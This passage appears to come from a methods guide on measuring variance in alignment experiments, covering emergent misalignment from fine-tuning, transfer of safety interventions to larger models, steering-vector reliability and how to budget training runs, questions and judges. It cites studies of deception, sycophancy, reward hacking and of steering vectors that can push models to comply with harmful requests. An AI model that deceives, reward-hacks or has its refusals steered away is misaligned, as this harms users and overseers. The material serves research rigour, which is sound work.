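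The counts of significant results do not prove an interaction. If the effect of medical advice were 3 points larger than that of insecure code in every model, a small model would go from 0.2 with insecure code to 3.2 with medical advice, and a large one from 3.7 to 6.7. All the models would show a significant effect with medical advice, although the difference between the datasets would be the same in each. To establish an interaction, researchers have to compare the sizes of the effects.

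Schreiber and Goldstein cite results from Chua and colleagues suggesting that the effect of the training dataset, measured in percentage points, depends on model size. Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after training on medical data. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the rate after medical training was only 0–9%, so changing the dataset can have added at most 9 points. Size still matters when models are trained on medical data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical experiment, the correlation between size and effect was 0.90, higher than for code.

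The choice of test also complicates the results. Several categories in the alignment benchmark concern harm and human safety, which are directly relevant to reckless medical advice. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, only seven of the twelve models got worse after medical training. Ten of the twelve had the same result with both kinds of training data, with six getting worse both times and four neither time. This suggests that some starting models are more prone than others to become untruthful, whichever dataset they train on. With only twelve models, the pattern is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072).

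An experiment that trains every model on every dataset can measure how the two interact only if it includes at least two training runs for each combination. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their results can show that the effect differs between combinations, but not how much of that difference would remain with new seeds.

### Transfer to larger models

Researchers often develop an intervention on a small model and hope that it will work on a larger one. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether ten interventions did, in work for Anthropic's fellows programme (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could try many methods because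 training a model with each one took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

For each problem, the researchers chose one of the leading methods and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. All ten methods kept their gain on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In automated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the larger models were at least as safe as their baselines. The researchers had used the unseen benchmark, but not the conversations, to choose between the leading methods, so the conversations are the cleaner test.

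If the methods had no effect at the larger size, all ten would show improvement only about 0.1% of the time. This calculation allows for variation between training runs, because each problem had a separate training run with a different method. It supports a claim about the ten methods as a group, but each method has only one comparison between two sizes, so luck in one training run could make its gain look larger or smaller than it is.

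Moving to a larger model also changed the training data, because about three quarters of the methods that the agents proposed build training examples from the target model's own answers. A gain that persists when the model, data and training run all change is good evidence for a claim about the method. If a gain had shrunk, the researchers could not have told which change was responsible.

For each problem, Chen and colleagues chose the target model with the most room for improvement. They studied deception in Gemma-2-2B and social bias in Olmo-3-7B, so the results do not show whether the method for deception would work as well on an Olmo model, or whether some problems transfer better than others.

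The range of sizes is also modest. Even a model 4.7 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model has only 33 billion parameters, well below the 200 billion at which Schreiber and Goldstein suspect a threshold for emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues reduced all ten problems together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, but they ran a new week-long search on each. Their results are therefore evidence that the search works at larger sizes, but they don't show whether a method found on a small model would work on a larger one.

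## Variation in steering-vector results

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations while it runs. Researchers most often find one by averaging over examples, which involves no training and so has no training seed. The results still depend on the examples, the prompt template, the layer and strength of the intervention, and the questions researchers apply the vector to.

### Building a vector from contrasting examples

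A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. To build a difference-of-means vector for honesty, a team collects questions that each have an honest and a dishonest answer. It runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer attached, and records the activations at the answer token in one chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

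**u** = (1/*n*) Σ (**a**⁺ − **a**⁻)

Here *n* is the number of questions, and **a**⁺ and **a**⁻ are the activations with the honest and dishonest answers. When the model answers a new question, the team adds λ**u** to the activations **a** in that layer. The size of λ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value pushes the model towards dishonesty.

Computing a steering vector from the same examples, template and layer gives the same result every time, apart from rounding. There is therefore no variance from training seeds, and the sampling of examples replaces the sampling of training data as a source of variance. A claim about steering for honesty in general needs an error bar that includes variation between sets of examples. Measuring this variation takes much less compute than measuring variation in fine-tuning, because a new vector requires only a few hundred runs of the model.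 The team chooses the template, layer and strength, so it can state them in a recipe claim and treat them as fixed.

### Unstable vectors and uneven effects

Researchers call steering unreliable for two different reasons. The vector may be unstable, meaning that it changes when computed from a new sample of examples. Or its effect may be uneven, meaning that the same vector shifts the model's behavior in the intended direction on some inputs and in the opposite direction on others. Using more examples makes a vector more stable, but even a perfectly stable vector can have an uneven effect.

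A steering vector's average effect can be estimated precisely even when the effect varies widely between questions. Suppose a vector raises the model's preference for honest answers by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6 across questions (the numbers are invented). With 500 test questions, the 95% interval for the average is 0.77 to 1.23. But if the effects are normally distributed, the vector lowers that preference on 35% of questions. Testing 5,000 questions would narrow the interval but leave the 35% unchanged.

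Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about one behaviour or personality trait, and tested them on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each test question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of this preference against steering strength is the question's steerability. It varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half the questions. The researchers calculated the preference from the model's scores for the two answers, without sampling, so the negative slopes are not sampling noise.

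Some of the unevenness came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced their examples so that the target answer was equally often A or B, and equally often Yes or No where that applied, but the vectors still tended to work better when the target answer was a particular letter or word. The favoured option differed between datasets, and in some this bias explained much of the variance between questions. It is therefore safer to treat the answer format as a fixed facet and report each format separately. Otherwise a vector that partly steers towards the letter B could be mistaken for one that steers towards a behaviour.

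*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether better examples would help. The study used 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B Chat, built each vector from 250 examples, and tested it on 500 other questions. It compared seven templates for the examples, which differed in whether they attached the answer, gave an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and included five worked examples. It tested all the vectors on questions in one standard format.

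Every template shifted the average preference in the intended direction, and none was clearly better than the others. But depending on the template, it shifted the opposite way on 29–43% of test questions. This share varied more between datasets, from 9.5–22.5% in the six most steerable to about half in the six least steerable. A shift in preference does not always change the answer the model gives, so the share of answers that became worse would be smaller.

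The templates gave similar average effects even though their vectors pointed in different directions. Braun compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors built from the same dataset with different templates, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. One reason is that the activations come from just after the model has read the answer if the template includes one, and from just before the model would answer if it doesn't.

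Datasets that were easy to steer with one template were usually easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations between templates exceeded 0.8. The correlations were much weaker for individual questions, and some pairs of templates had a negative correlation. Two templates can therefore have the same average effect while helping on different questions, which is an interaction between template and item.

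In the same experiments, the most stable vectors steered no more reliably than the rest. These vectors were built with an instruction and no attached answer, and on most datasets ten pairs of examples were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from the full data. Stability was a better guide to steering when the template stayed the same, since behaviours whose examples gave more similar directions were also easier to steer.

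Braun concludes that adding one constant vector is too simple for some behaviours, because the change needed differs between inputs. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, offer a related explanation, that a difference-of-means vector mixes several concepts. They separated a vector for unsafe answers into parts and found that some concerned refusal. Removing those parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. A mixed vector could well help on one question and hurt on another, but they did not measure how often this happens.

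Increasing the steering strength is not a good remedy for weak effects. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. Multiplying the vector by 8 shifted the model's preference on almost all of them, but often made its answers incoherent or off topic.

### Redrawing the examples

Braun tested how many examples are needed to produce a stable vector. For each dataset, Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and compared the resulting vectors with the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

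A short calculation shows why some datasets need more examples than others. Suppose the difference for each pair is the true vector plus an independent deviation, and let *k* be the average squared length of the deviations divided by the squared length of the true vector. Averaging *n* pairs divides the squared deviation by *n*, so the cosine similarity with the true vector is about

1/√(1 + *k*/*n*)

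In the easiest datasets to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the final vector, and in the hardest it was more than four times as long. Because the deviations are on average perpendicular to the true vector, these ratios give *k* ≈ 2² − 1 = 3 and *k* ≈ 4² − 1 = 15. With 10 pairs, the expected similarity is 0.88 for the easy datasets and 0.63 for the hard ones. With 100 pairs, it rises to 0.99 and 0.93, in line with the measured curves.

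Two vectors built from separate sets of examples are less similar, because both contain noise. Their expected similarity is 1/(1 + *k*/*n*), or 0.87 for a hard dataset with 100 pairs in each set. The subsets in the convergence test came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the test slightly overstates a vector's similarity to one built from new examples.

The number of examples also affects comparisons between templates. In a shorter workshop paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied too much to show real differences between templates. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors computed from different draws had similarities above 0.99. A study that compares two templates using one small set of examples for each could easily mistake variation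 caused by the choice of examples for an effect of the template.

Cosine similarity is only an indirect measure of how much a steering vector changes behaviour. A vector with a similarity of 0.95 to the reference still has a component perpendicular to the reference that is 31% as long as the vector. That component may have no effect, or it may affect some other behaviour. A team therefore has to apply the redrawn vectors and measure the effect of each.

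*CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds steering vectors from interpretable features in several layers of Gemma-2-2B, drew the examples for its vectors twice from fixed pools. The vectors from the two draws had an average similarity of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. Toxicity fell by an average of 0.175 (standard deviation 0.011) and sycophancy by 0.073 (standard deviation 0.003). These standard deviations are small, but with only two draws, the 95% interval for the toxicity figure extends to about 0.35, twice the average reduction.

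The broadest measurements come from SteerScope, a test suite that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They tested 23 methods for making a model bring a given concept into its answers, using two Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero.

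Yang and colleagues measured sample sensitivity by drawing five subsets of 24 examples for each of 50 concepts and applying each method to every subset. They fixed the training seed, the strength and the 20 test prompts per concept, and set the temperature to zero to avoid sampling noise. A method's sensitivity is the standard deviation of its gain over the five subsets, averaged over concepts. The table gives results for five of the methods and a control.

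| Method | Gain, 2B model | Sample sensitivity, 2B model | Gain, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (uses no examples) | 0.785 | 0 | 1.062 |
| A-PSR (learned, applied at every layer) | 0.628 | 0.119 | 0.914 |
| RePS (learned from preferences) | 0.202 | 0.080 | 0.583 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned, one direction) | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.233 |
| Difference of means | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Control (difference of means with random labels) | −0.017 | 0.034 | 0.007 |

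On the smaller model, the difference-of-means vectors have the lowest sensitivity of the four methods that use examples, mainly because they have little effect. The control, whose labels carry no information about the concept, is almost as sensitive. The difference of means is the least stable of the four relative to its gain, because its standard deviation is larger than its average effect. A-PSR varies three times as much, but this variation is only about a fifth of its gain. Yang and colleagues therefore report the gain alongside the sensitivity.

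These sensitivities are for a vector representing one concept. If chance differences are independent between concepts, they largely cancel in an average over 50 concepts, and the standard deviation for the difference of means falls from 0.039 to about 0.006. A method's average gain is therefore much more repeatable than the effect of any single vector. A team steering one model towards honesty needs the single-vector figure.

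In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) steered refusals in two 8-billion-parameter models using larger sets of examples, with 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers for each vector. Their steerability score is the share of prompts on which a vector can reverse the model's behaviour, averaged over making it comply with harmful requests and making it refuse harmless ones. Across ten random subsets of their pooled data, the score averaged 0.966 on Tülu-3-8B (range 0.949 to 0.981) and 0.943 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (range 0.929 to 0.965).

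If those spreads run from the lowest to the highest of the ten results, they imply standard deviations of about 0.01, close to the standard errors that Bodin and colleagues report for single vectors. Those standard errors account only for the sampling of prompts. Including the variation between example sets would make the error bar on a single vector roughly 1.5 times as wide.

Choosing the examples that most resembled the model's own training data produced vectors that scored 0.974 to 0.979 on Tülu, above the random average. But those scores lie within the spread of the random subsets, so a lucky random draw could do as well. The scores of two single-draw vectors would have to differ by about 0.03 before the particular examples drawn became an unlikely explanation for the difference.

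The choice of dataset affected scores much more than the random draw of examples did. Vectors from seven safety datasets, with one draw of 256 examples from each, scored from 0.730 to 0.990 on Tülu. That gap is far too large to be due to the luck of the draw, but the three datasets that scored 0.924, 0.928 and 0.929 are too close to rank.

### Choosing the layer and strength

With most steering methods, a team chooses the layer and strength after computing the vector, usually by trying many combinations. Reporting the best result on the evaluation questions overstates the effect, just as reporting the best of several trained models does.

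Suppose a vector is equally effective at 14 strengths, and the team measures each effect with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 14 results will overstate the effect by about 3.4 points on average. In practice, the team asks the model the same questions at every strength, so the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the bias falls to 1.7 points. The bias grows as the team searches more settings. For 14 strengths at each of 26 layers, the expected bias with independent errors is about 2.9 standard errors, compared with 1.7 standard errors for 14 strengths at a single layer.

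Yang and colleagues used average overall scores on the evaluation set to choose one strength for each method, and they acknowledge that this "may introduce some optimism". The bias is probably small, because each average covers up to 500 concepts with ten prompts each. It favours the steering methods, because most of them had 14 strengths to choose from and prompting had only one setting. This makes it easier to trust the paper's main conclusion that no steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without more side effects.

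The sensitivity figures also omit variation from choosing the steering strength. Yang and colleagues chose each strength using all 144 examples per concept and kept it for the vectors built from 24. A team starting with 24 examples would have to choose its own strength, and might choose differently with a different draw. To include that variation, the team would have to choose the strength again for every redrawn vector.

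Bodin and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of the tested strengths reverses the model's behaviour without making the answer degenerate. They state that they are measuring whether some strength works, not which works best. This score can be much higher than any single strength would achieve, and a user could not reproduce it without knowing which strength suits each prompt. Testing several strengths also gives the judge more chances to record a false success. If the judge wrongly recorded a success 5% of the time at each of eight strengths, and its errors were independent, 34% of prompts would count as successes even if the vector did nothing.

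Choosing the settings on separate questions solves this problem. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for the final test. The best layer was similar across datasets, so they used layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen for every behaviour. They also summarised the effect by its slope over all seven steering strengths, so they didn't have to pick one.

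Choosing a separate layer for each vector makes the vectors harder to compare. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer, such as a cue in the prompt. For one type of cue, the researchers built vectors from several question sets on Gemma-3 12B. Most had similarities of 0.72 to 0.91, but one was unlike all the others. The layer selected for that vector was layer 3, very early in the model, so the mismatch could come from the layer, the questions or both. The researchers also built another set of difference-of-means vectors for different cues, all at one middle layer, and these vectors had an average similarity of 0.88.

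Using the same layer number in different models does not make their results directly comparable. In SteerScope, the gain from the difference of means was about eight times larger on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one. Both tests used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% through the larger. The larger gain might therefore reflect the layer's relative depth as well as the model's size.

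### Vectors learned by training

Some methods learn the vector by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step until the model gives the desired answers. If the vector starts from random values, as in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), training depends on a random seed. That paper's method also learns the vector's strength together with its direction, so no one has to choose the strength afterwards. The researchers still had to search for good starting sizes and learning rates, but only once per model layer rather than once per vector.

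Learned vectors can differ greatly between seeds. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that made Gemma 3 12B treat a meaningless codename as the name of a particular mathematical function. Five training runs for the same function produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. These vectors were also unlike the one obtained by subtracting the activations for the codename from those for the real function.

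Different directions can still have the same effect. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) fitted steering vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning in image-generating models. Three training seeds gave nearly the same gain on each of two tests. On a test of whether images contained the requested text, fits from two starting points also gave nearly the same gain, although their vectors had a similarity of only 0.33. Low similarity between learned vectors is therefore weak evidence that their effects will differ. A team should compare the effects directly, including on behaviours outside the training objective, where training does not constrain the effects to be similar.

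SteerScope kept the training seed at 42 whenever it redrew the examples, so its sensitivities for learned methods don't include variation between seeds. The intervals around its main results reflect only variation from the choice of concepts. As with fine-tuning, a team can capture variation from both the examples and the seed by changing them together for each new vector.

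## Choosing how many runs, questions and judges to use

Training runs, questions, sampled answers and judges all draw on one budget, so spending more on one leaves less for the others. A team can use generalizability theory to calculate how many of each to use. The team states its claim, lists the facets treated as random in that claim, estimates their variance components in a small pilot, and then looks for the design within budget that has the smallest standard error.

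### Running a pilot

Suppose the claim is that a fine-tuning recipe makes Llama 3.1 8B give fewer misaligned answers. This is a recipe claim, so training runs, questions and sampled answers are random factors, and the starting model is fixed. If the recipe includes generating the training data, each run should use a newly generated dataset.

In a crossed pilot, every run answers the same questions. Each run answers each question at least twice so that the team can separate the interaction between runs and questions from sampling noise. The table shows how a pilot with three runs, each answering 100 questions twice, could yield the invented variance components used earlier, again with a fixed baseline. In each row, the team computes a variance and subtracts the part expected from noise.

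| Variance computed from the pilot | Value | Part due to noise | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two answers by one model to one question | 1,600 | none | σ²ₑ = 1,600 |
| Between the two-answer averages, after removing each run's and each question's average | 900 | 1,600/2 | σ²ₛᵢ = 100 |
| Between the questions' averages | 700 | 900/3 | σ²ᵢ = 400 |
| Between the runs' averages | 25 | 900/100 | σ²ₛ = 16 |

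The last row is the least certain because, with three runs, the true standard deviation between runs could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points. Pilots work better for facets that are easy to repeat. In one of Messing's tests, a small pilot led to the same advice about grading as a study 4.5 times its size, but neither required training a model.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, carried out the whole procedure with training seeds as a facet. The study trained two kinds of small agent to find an object in a grid world, using 30 seeds for each kind. It tested every agent on 64 maps and repeated each test three times. It then used the estimated variance components to calculate how many seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two kinds, if both used the same seeds.

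| Outcome | Tests per agent | Seeds for a 10-point difference | Seeds for a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maps solved | 1 | 11 | 43 |
| Share of maps solved | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Yes-or-no verdict that the agent learned the task | 1 | 93 | 369 |
| Yes-or-no verdict that the agent learned the task | 3 | 46 | 183 |

Repeating the tests helped little in measuring the share of maps solved, because most of the variance in that outcome came from real differences between seeds. For the verdict, 76% of the variance was evaluation noise, so repeating the tests halved the number of seeds needed. A rule such as "use ten seeds" therefore cannot suit every outcome, even within one experiment.

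The number of seeds a study needs depends as much on the claim as on the outcome. Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 seeds to estimate the gap between the two kinds of agent to within 5 points on the same 64 maps. To make a claim about new maps, the study would need 178 seeds unless it also added maps.

### Comparing designs at equal cost

Suppose a team has a budget of 10,000 units. A training run uses 1,000 units, and generating and grading an answer uses 1 unit in total. The variance formula from the theory section gives the standard error of each design, with one answer per question. The last column shows the 95% margin if the team has to estimate the variance from its own runs.

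| Runs | Questions put to every run | Standard error (points) | Margin, at most (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 4.0 | no estimate |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2.9 | ±37 |
| 3 | 2,333 | 2.4 | ±10 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 2.1 | ±7 |
| 6 | 666 | 1.9 | ±5 |
| 8 | 250 | 2.1 | ±5 |
| 9 | 111 | 2.7 | ±6 |

Six runs on 666 questions have less than half the standard error of one run on 9,000 questions. Adding runs reduces the margin of error even faster than the standard error, because the multiplier between them also shrinks. It is 12.71 with two runs (one degree of freedom), 4.30 with three, 2.78 with five and 2.57 with six. Two runs can therefore show that results vary, but an interval calculated from them is so wide that it is almost useless.

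The choice of design does not depend strongly on the pilot's uncertain estimate of the standard deviation between runs. If the true value were only 2 points, five runs would be best, with a standard error of 1.24 points compared with 1.30 for six. If it were 25 points, nine runs would be best, with a standard error of 8.6 points compared with 10.3 for six. Across that range, six runs give a standard error within 20% of the best, so a pilot can be precise enough for choosing a design even if it is too imprecise for calculating an interval.

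The team can also keep its three pilot runs and train three more. Only the second answers, 300 in all, are then partly wasted, and the standard error is still 1.9 points. This is fair only if the recipe stays the same and the team decides to keep the pilot runs before seeing whether the intervention worked.

The best split changes with the cost of training and the variance between runs.

| Change to the example | Best design | Standard error (points) | Standard error with one run |
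|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 runs, 666 questions | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| A run costs 100 units | 16 runs, 525 questions | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| A run costs 3,000 units | 3 runs, 333 questions | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Runs have a standard deviation of 8 points, not 4 | 8 runs, 250 questions | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, not 4 | 3 runs, 2,333 questions | 0.9 | 1.1 |

In the last case, a team with one run would lose little precision. But it could only know this from other runs.

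If new questions cost nothing, the team can do slightly better by giving each run its own. Seven runs with 428 different questions each have a standard error of 1.7 points, although the baseline then has to answer all 2,996. For such nested designs, the best number of answers per run is

√(variance within a run / variance between runs × cost of a run / cost of an answer)

In the example, this is √(2,100/16 × 1,000), or about 362. Because of the square root, making runs four times as expensive only doubles the best number of questions per run.

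Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, applied this rule, a standard result on sampling in stages, to AI agents that write programs to test research ideas. The choice was between having the agents write more programs for an idea and training each program from more seeds. At the costs they measured, one seed per program was best. In one of their two setups, a second seed would be worthwhile only if writing a program cost about 13 times as much as running a seed, and in the other, 9.5 times as much.

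The same reasoning applies to regenerated training data. In the earlier invented example, the variance was 9.1 between datasets and 1.75 between runs on one dataset. A second run on the same dataset would be worthwhile only if producing a dataset cost more than about ten times as much as a training run.

Cost also determines how many answers to sample per question. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves that if only the answers cost money, asking as many questions as possible and sampling one answer to each gives the smallest variance. Sampling more answers per question makes sense when the questions cost money too. If writing and checking a question costs as much as five answers, a team testing one model in the invented example should sample √(5 × 1,600/500) = 4 answers per question.

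### Adding judges

The example so far does not include variation between judges. Suppose judge models differ in how much they favour the fine-tuned model over the baseline, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Using a single judge then adds 4 to the variance, regardless of the number of runs or questions, and raises the standard error of the six-run design from 1.9 to 2.8 points.

Dividing the questions equally between three judges reduces it to 2.2 points. This needs no extra calls, as long as each judge grades both models' answers to its share of the questions. The calculation assumes that the judges' preferences are independent, so three judges from one model family would help less.

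Messing compared 360 designs for the safety benchmark in this way. Using more judges and fewer items lowered the standard error by 9% at the same cost as the usual design, which has one judge and one prompt. Beyond about 1,000 judge calls, further spending reduced the standard error little. The full experiment cost 120 times as much as the usual design, but its standard error was only slightly lower than that of a design that cost nine times as much as the usual one.

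An agent's attempt at a task can cost far more than grading it. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), which studies agents that search documents before answering, includes both costs in the variance formula. If an attempt costs 20 times as much as a grading, and the variance across repeated gradings is a quarter of the variance across repeated attempts, the best number of gradings per attempt is √(20/4), or about two.

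A computer can check every combination of run, question and judge counts that fits the budget. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) uses this kind of search for tests of computer-aided design programs. It sets negative variance estimates to zero before the search. If the estimate for training runs is set to zero, the search could recommend a single run, so a team should repeat the search with larger values of that variance that the pilot has not ruled out.

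### One run in each arm

A study that compares a single run with the intervention to a baseline cannot separate the effect of the intervention from the luck of that run. If the two models differ by 8 points, the intervention may always add 8 points, or it may add nothing and the run happened to be 8 points better than average. Both explanations predict exactly the same answers, so adding questions or using a more complicated statistical model cannot distinguish them without information from other runs.

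When the team has to train the baseline too, as in a comparison of two training datasets, both arms add run variance. If each arm has the same between-run variance, interaction variance and sampling noise as in the earlier example, and the arms vary independently, each of these components doubles in the difference between arms. Each repetition also uses twice as many units. The best design for 10,000 units then has three runs per arm and 666 questions, with a standard error of 3.6 points instead of 1.9.

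### Analysing a few runs

The simplest analysis treats the average effect from each run as one observation. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval is the mean of the three effects plus or minus 4.30 times their standard deviation divided by √3. In Han's study of Korean response styles, stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points in the three short-answer runs. The mean is 0.82 and the interval is −0.08 to 1.73. A multiplier of 1.96 would have given 0.41 to 1.23, which excludes zero.

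To include variation from the choice of questions, which all the runs share, the team can add the variance between the question averages:

V ≈ (variance between run averages)/*n*ₛ + (variance between question averages)/*n*ᵢ − (remaining variance)/(*n*ₛ*n*ᵢ)

The last term subtracts noise that the first two terms both include. With the pilot's figures, V is 25/3 + 700/100 − 900/300, or 12.3, so the standard error is 3.5 points.

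A mixed model estimates the average effect and all the variance components together. It is most useful when runs have different numbers of answers, or when some share a dataset. With few runs, it can estimate the variance between runs as zero, so the team should use a method that corrects for the small number of runs.

A component with a small share of the variance can also contribute most of the error in an average. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used a mixed model to attribute 2.9% of the variance to seeds, and called the correlation within seeds negligible. But with more than about 33 observations per seed, seeds would contribute most of the error in an overall average, because averaging within a seed shrinks only the other 97.1%. The paper also resampled its 20 seeds to check its conclusions, and they held.

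A two-level bootstrap, such as the Multi-Bootstrap described earlier, has to keep all results from the same run together. *RUBRIC* (2026) proves that resampling results from the same seed separately understates the variance when those results are positively correlated.

This bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. If the team has three runs and resamples only the runs, there is a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) that all three draws pick the lowest run, so the middle 95% of the results extends from the lowest run to the highest. For a symmetric distribution, that range contains the true average only 75% of the time, because all three runs fall on the same side of it the other 25%. With five normally distributed runs, the bootstrap interval contains the true average roughly 85% of the time.

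*Commutator Memory* (2026) resampled three seeds with ten trials each and acknowledges that the resulting intervals are too coarse for formal 95% inference. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) resampled five datasets and warns that its intervals are narrow because those datasets were similar, not because the sample was large. For three to ten runs, using per-run averages with the wider multiplier is safer than resampling and easier to explain.

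### Borrowing variance from other runs

A study with many conditions can sometimes repeat the training for only a few and use the variation between those runs as an estimate for the rest. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026), which studies the internal directions behind emergent misalignment, took this approach. One experiment divided a fixed amount of bad training data among one, two or four subjects and measured how much more probable misaligned answers became, in nats (units of natural log-probability).

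The four-subject mixture had three training seeds and a harmless mixture had two. The single-subject models used for comparison had one each. Nadaf first bootstrapped over the test prompts, or probes. To this variance Nadaf added a seed variance pooled from all the conditions with more than one seed, and applied the pooled value to the conditions with only one. For two arms with *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, the general form is

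SE² = SE²(probes) + σ²(pooled) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The main comparison was between the model trained on all four subjects and one made by adding the weight changes of four single-subject models. Training on the subjects together had an extra effect of 12.6 nats (interval 9.3 to 16.0). This interval implies a total standard error of about 1.7 nats, while the pooled standard deviation between seeds was only 0.21 nats, so seed variance hardly widened the interval. Even if the seed variance were several times larger, the extra effect would still be well above zero.

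The addition might have mattered more in another of Nadaf's experiments, where each condition had only one training run and the tests accounted only for variation between probes. Preventing fine-tuning from changing certain directions in the weights lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 nats for random directions.

On the same kind of measure, the pooled standard deviation in the multi-subject experiment was 0.18 nats, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.26. The 0.54-nat reduction is about twice that, and the 0.39-nat gap between the two constraints is one and a half times. This check is rough because the experiments used different probes, and sharing a seed may have made the models more alike. Still, chance variation between runs could have produced much of the gap.

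Pooling run-to-run variance across conditions can make single-run results look much less certain. Suppose two conditions have three runs each, with standard deviations of 3 and 5 points. The pooled variance is (9 + 25)/2, or 17. Suppose two other conditions have one run each, and the standard error of their difference is 3 points when only item variance is counted. Adding the pooled variance once for each condition gives a full standard error of √(9 + 17 + 17), or 6.6 points. Because the pooled estimate has only four degrees of freedom, the margin of error is up to ±18 points.

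The method assumes that training varies equally in every condition, which can't be checked with only one run per condition. That assumption fails if the intervention itself makes training more or less stable, or if one condition occasionally produces a very bad run. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, reports that runs using 4-bit numbers had about a third of the standard deviation of runs using 16-bit numbers, so their variances differed by a factor of about nine. Pooling the two variances equally would give an estimate about five times too large for the 4-bit runs and little more than half the true value for the 16-bit runs.

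Han's runs are another reason for caution, because they spread far more widely with one training text than with another. The runs used for pooling should therefore resemble the single-run conditions in their data, length of training and outcome. If the repeated conditions have clearly different spreads, the largest spread is safer to use than the pooled value.

### When retraining seems too expensive

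Researchers often say they used a single run because training is expensive. In the example, though, six runs cost no more in total than one, because the team asked fewer questions. The cost argument is strongest when a second run would exceed the whole budget, as it may in pretraining.

Detecting a small effect is expensive even when each run is cheap, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs in each arm, and detecting a 3-point gain takes 44.

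Reducing the variance also reduces the number of runs needed. In Verma's comparison, the lower variance of 4-bit training cut the number of seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. But the result then applies to 4-bit training, which may behave differently. Using a less noisy outcome avoids this problem if it measures the same thing. A team can often get one by reporting a rate instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

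Another objection is that one run can be enough. Verma accepts a single seed for some measurements, but not for gains from training. The main example is the average number of words a fast helper model could draft before the main model rejected one. Testing many prompts can give a precise average for a pair of finished models. Verma retracted an earlier claim that 4-bit training loses no quality, because the claim relied on one seed.

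A single run can also be convincing if its effect is much larger than any plausible variation between runs. The team can make this argument explicit by calculating how much variation would overturn the result. In the opening example, the effect was 8 points with an item-only standard error of 2.1. It stays significant at the 5% level only if

√(2.1² + σ²ₛ) < 8/1.96

which means a standard deviation between runs of less than about 3.5 points. If the baseline were also a newly trained model with the same variance, the limit would be 2.5 points. Readers can compare these limits with published results for similar training. Some of the studies described earlier found standard deviations below 1 point and others more than 4, so an 8-point effect from one run would be convincing for some recipes and not for others.

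### What to claim and report

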